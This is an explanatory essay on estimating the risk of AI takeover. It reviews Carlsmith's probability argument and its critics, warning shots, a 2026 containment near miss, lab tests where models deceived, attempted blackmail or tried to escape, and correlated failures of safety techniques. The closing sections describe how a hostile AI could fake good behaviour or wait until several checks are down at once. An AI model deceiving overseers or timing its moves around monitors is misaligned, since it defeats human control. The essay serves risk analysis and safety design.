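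Events since 2021 have raised the probability of the first two premises most. AI systems have settled mathematical problems that experts had been unable to solve for decades. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign in which its coding tool had carried out most of the operation with little human direction. Companies compete to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so the incentives clearly exist. A 35% chance that nobody could build a system with all three of Carlsmith's properties by 2070 now looks far too high, though someone could still dispute whether any current system has all three.

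If the first two premises are certain and the others keep their old values, the product is 9.9%, almost double the original. The third premise may also have become more likely. Carlsmith gave it 40% partly because he thought 50 years was a long time to learn to control AI systems' objectives, and developers may have had much less time. The last three premises remain untested, because no AI system has caused anything close to $1 trillion of damage.

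### Too many steps or too few

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, thought 5% was far too low. Carlsmith had also written a three-premise version with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

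Soares blamed part of the difference on what Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People who are unsure about a step tend to give it a middling probability, so their final estimate depends on how many steps they list. At 50% each, three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%, even if both lists describe the same event.

People may also fail to adjust the odds of later steps after earlier ones have happened. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages on the way to the Republican nomination, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination, though one such result doesn't prove that 2% was wrong. A candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than expected and should get better odds for the fourth.

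In an invented example, society is equally likely to be careful or careless with AI, and each of six steps towards disaster has a 20% chance if it is careful and an 80% chance if it is careless. The chance of all six happening is 13%, much higher than the 1.6% found by multiplying together the average chance of each step, which is 50%. The difference arises because each step that happens is evidence that society is careless, which makes the next step more likely. Once the first five have happened, the sixth has a chance of about 80%.

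Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, finds this mistake in a more recent estimate by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, which has five steps:

- a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents
- a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make them safe
- a 30% chance that better methods fail too
- a 40% chance that people don't shut the systems down after near misses
- an 80% chance that the systems are able to defeat humanity

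The product is 2.6%. Harms objects that the "better methods" include much of what ordinary training involves, so they are less likely to work if ordinary training has failed. Raising the third figure from 30% to 65%, for example, would raise the product to 5.6%.

A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the EA Forum, gives the example of a disaster that happens if two conditions coincide or if a third holds alone. If the first two have a 20% chance each and the third has a 5% chance, all independent, the disaster has an 8.8% chance, but someone who considered only the coincidence would estimate 4%. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one leads to disaster. If all ten depended on the same conditions and could only happen together, the chance would be 5%.

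For AI, the other routes include people deliberately using it to cause a catastrophe, and a gradual loss of human control without a violent takeover. Carlsmith accepted that the 5% was a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, and would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. But he doubted that such scenarios made up more than half of the risk, since in almost any story of an AI takeover, the AI does enormous damage and disempowers humanity.

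Using fewer steps can cause the opposite error. Carlsmith points out that a short argument may hide how many things must go wrong. Bentham's Bulldog adds that people often forget to multiply the probabilities, and find a detailed story convincing because each part sounds plausible. Some outcomes do need several conditions, such as being struck by lightning while winning the lottery.

Soares recommends dividing survival into steps as well, but this can exaggerate the danger in the same way. In an example from Harms, humanity must survive AI in each of the next hundred years. If someone gives each year a cautious-sounding 99% chance of survival, the calculated chance of extinction within the century is 63%.

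People who accept the same steps can still reach very different estimates. According to *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, reviewers who used Carlsmith's framework differed by a factor of about a million, which can happen if they disagree by a factor of ten on each of six premises. A reader who can't decide between estimates should average the final probabilities, which gives the high ones the most influence. For example, someone who is 90% confident in Carlsmith's original 5% and 10% confident in Soares's 77% should put the risk at about 12%.

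### Three accounts of what would come first

The near-miss step lowers Bentham's Bulldog's estimate from 6.5% to 2.6%. Whether near misses are likely depends on how an AI catastrophe would develop.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a single capable and hostile AI system would do little visible harm until it could win. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", because a system able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that let people stop it. They also argue that damage doesn't grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as an animal a tenth of the way to being human doesn't travel a tenth of the way to the Moon.

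Soares made a similar point when he told Carlsmith that an AI designing tiny machines to kill people can't do 90% of the damage if it gets only 90% of the way to a working design. Carlsmith was not convinced, because most technologies work badly at first. The first powered planes, in 1903, flew only hundreds of feet, and it took years to reach the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic.

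On a second account, partial failures would therefore come first. Carlsmith thought it plausible that weaker systems would lie, break out of contained environments or take resources without permission, and that people would catch them. Such failures could grow more severe, with AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure before people regained control. AI abilities are uneven, so a system might be very good at hacking but misjudge how people will respond. And a system that expects its developers to replace it soon has little to gain from waiting for a better opportunity.

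The two accounts differ largely over how good a chance of success a hostile system would need before it acted. Suppose that systems try to seize power as soon as their chance of success reaches *p*, and that attempts are independent. The average number of failed attempts for each success is then (1 − *p*)/*p*, as with near misses that lack a single condition. If systems try at a 1% chance, they fail 99 times for each success on average. If they wait for a 90% chance, they fail once for every nine successes, and the chance of seeing a failure before the first success is only 10%.

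More capable systems should be better at judging their chances and at hiding. Carlsmith therefore expected warning shots to become rarer as AI improved, whether or not it became safer. Both accounts could be right if weak systems produce many visible failures and strong ones produce few.

Both accounts above end in a takeover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, caused by one abrupt, large-scale event, with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an otherwise manageable shock causes a collapse. These harms include disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs. They make one another worse by reducing trust in institutions and those institutions' ability to respond.

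In the accumulative account, society resembles a power grid that is losing its spare capacity. As in the branching model of blackouts, very large failures could become much more likely while typical AI incidents grew only moderately worse.

| Account | Intermediate events it predicts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| One capable, hostile system | Few, and mostly from much weaker systems | Strong systems that often make serious attempts and fail |
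| Uneven abilities and many weaker systems | Failures of increasing severity before any takeover | A sudden takeover, or strong systems that hide their aims for years |
| Accumulated harms | Many, with each making the next worse | Institutions that recover as quickly as before |

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). One barrier failed and no serious harm is publicly known, which makes the incident a near miss for containment, but it was a near miss for a catastrophe only if the model might have used the access to cause one.

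A precursor analysis like those for reactors would have to estimate the chances of the other steps needed for a catastrophe: that the model would try to escape or gain power, that people would fail to stop it, and that it would be capable of great damage. Reactor analysts have decades of data on pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data for these steps, so estimates could differ as widely as those of Carlsmith's reviewers.

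The table classifies the main kinds of recent incident.

| Incident | Harm | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| A research model gained limited internet access | None publicly known | Near miss for containment |
| In laboratory tests, models deceived people, attempted blackmail or tried to escape | None, because researchers had staged the situation | Neither |
| Chatbots reinforced users' delusions, and some of those users died | Severe for individuals, and spread over many cases | Intermediate event, if counted together |
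| People used AI agents to break into companies and government agencies | Stolen data | Intermediate event caused by misuse |

The laboratory tests show that one condition for a takeover, a willingness to act against people's instructions, can appear in current models, but not how often it would appear outside a test. They are closer to a test of a single pump than to a near miss at a working plant. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the escape attempts happened only a small fraction of the time, in contrived scenarios, and that the models may have been role-playing.

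The hacking campaigns give the second account only limited support, because the AI agents did what their users asked and so nobody lost control of them. The campaigns are better evidence about Carlsmith's first premise, because they show AI doing something that brings power. The campaigns and the harms to chatbot users also fit the accumulative account, but those harms would exist even if society were not becoming more fragile. Testing that account requires measuring whether institutions now take longer to recover from attacks or whether one incident makes the next worse.

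The record so far is only weak evidence for any of the three accounts over the others. Suppose someone thinks that a failed AI takeover serious enough to make headlines would have had a 5% chance of happening by now under the first account and a 20% chance under the second. The absence of such an event favours the first account by 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. Under both accounts, weak systems would misbehave in small ways, and both are consistent with no system yet having been strong enough to try anything larger.

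A future fall in reported misbehaviour would also be ambiguous. Carlsmith gives the example of a developer who penalises a model for lying. The developer may then catch fewer lies because the model has learned to be honest, or because it has learned to tell only lies that nobody will detect.

### Whether people would respond

Warnings reduce the risk only if people act on them. Carlsmith thought that serious AI incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and noted that nuclear accidents had helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. But some developers may carry on despite such warnings, for profit or to keep up with rivals. Greenhouse gas emissions likewise continued, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about global warming by the 1980s.

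Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. They think the Covid pandemic should have led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even without proof that a laboratory caused it. Such research largely continued. They also expect any clear AI disaster to come from a fairly weak system, and people to draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue for building better AI quickly to defend against the next one.

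They argue that when an AI model misbehaves, its developers don't understand it well enough to find the cause, so they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. They contrast this with NASA's response to the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and they changed the design.

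OpenAI's response in 2026 was stronger than we would expect from that argument. The company interrupted its most valuable work for eleven days, and it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. A developer can improve a barrier like this without knowing why a model got past the old one, but a better barrier doesn't make the model itself safer. And one company's reaction to a harmless incident is weak evidence of how competing companies and governments would react to a harmful one.

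### What incident databases can show

Public databases of AI incidents can show what kinds of harm have happened, who suffered them and which safeguards failed. They are much less useful for estimating how often harm happens or how severe it could become.

The AI Incident Database, one of the largest of its kind, relies heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover serious incidents. Suppose, as in the earlier cascade example, that 900 incidents each cause 1 unit of damage, 90 cause 10, 9 cause 100 and one causes 1,000. If the press reports 1% of the smallest incidents, 10% of the next group and all the rest, the database will contain 9 incidents of each of the three smaller sizes, plus the largest. The largest will then be one in 28 recorded incidents instead of one in 1,000, so the tail will look far heavier than it is.

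Near misses are even easier to overlook, because people outside the company may never learn of them. Unlike US reactor operators, AI developers can still choose whether to disclose most near misses, although some recent laws require them to report the most serious incidents. The number of published near misses may therefore depend more on how open companies are than on how safe their systems are.

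A rising count of incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how much people use AI. If use triples and incidents double, each use has become a third less likely to cause one. It may also be unclear whether AI was involved. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, for example, nobody could immediately confirm whether the attackers had used AI.

Even a complete record would cover only the systems that people have used so far, and a stronger system could cause a worse incident than any of those did. This problem is more serious for AI than for the history of wars, because AI abilities change greatly within a year or two.

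Financial damage may also be the wrong measure. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes a workshop whose participants found Carlsmith's $1 trillion threshold a poor fit for some kinds of takeover. An AI system might gain power because people willingly gave it more and more responsibility, or through manipulation and economic pressure. Such a system could be close to taking control without having destroyed anything. To detect this, a database would also need to record what AI systems can access, how much money or computing power they control, and whether people can still overrule them.

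### Whether safety measures fail together

AI developers increasingly rely on several safety measures at once, so that one can work if another fails. Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this protects much less if the measures share weaknesses, as identical reactor pumps do.

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for *alignment*, which means making AI systems do what people intend:

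- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another AI system does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find and change patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty.
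- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, then uses the combined result to train a stronger one.

They then judged which of seven conditions could defeat each technique.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| People are unwilling to accept the cost or lower performance of a safe system | Scientist AI, iterated amplification, perhaps debate |
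| AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, perhaps Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, perhaps Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes wider misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
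| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest techniques to add to current models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. Using all three may therefore add much less protection than it seems to. Suppose each fails 10% of the time and half of those failures have a cause that defeats all three. All three would then fail together about 5% of the time under the beta-factor model, which engineers use for reactor pumps, compared with 0.1% if their failures were independent. A fourth technique that fails 30% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the 5% to 1.5%.

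Dung and Mai therefore recommend prioritising techniques with different weaknesses, even if they are individually less reliable. Debate and representation engineering are a promising pair because the only weakness they clearly share is that good behaviour may not carry over to new situations. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in the most capable models.

These are two researchers' judgements, not measurements. Two techniques that share a weakness may not fail on the same occasion, so counting shared weaknesses doesn't show how correlated their failures are. Some of the entries are also debatable. For instance, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, although Dung and Mai say elsewhere in the paper that it may be. They also left out monitoring, safety testing and legal controls, which may fail for different reasons from training methods.

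A hostile AI could defeat even independent safety measures by waiting until they all fail at once. Suppose three checks are each out of order 1% of the time, independently of one another. A fault that occurs at random would get past all three only one time in a million. But an AI that could see when the checks were down would have a 63% chance of finding all three down at least once in a million moments. Floods and valve failures aren't timed to exploit such gaps, so failure rates from ordinary accidents may make the same defences look much safer than they would be against a capable opponent.

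OpenAI has begun writing *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before release. Since the pause, a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Cutting off internet access and stopping output don't depend on the model's training having worked, so they should share fewer weaknesses with human feedback than another training method would.

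These measures are still not fully independent. Someone has to notice a problem before ordering a halt, so a model that had learned to fake good behaviour could defeat both its training and the halt system. OpenAI also uses its strongest models to test the containment continually, and those models might overlook weaknesses or collude with the model they are helping to contain. A safety case that multiplies the failure rates of several measures therefore needs evidence about how often they fail together. Developers could collect some of this evidence by training a model to evade one measure through deception and recording how many others it also evades.
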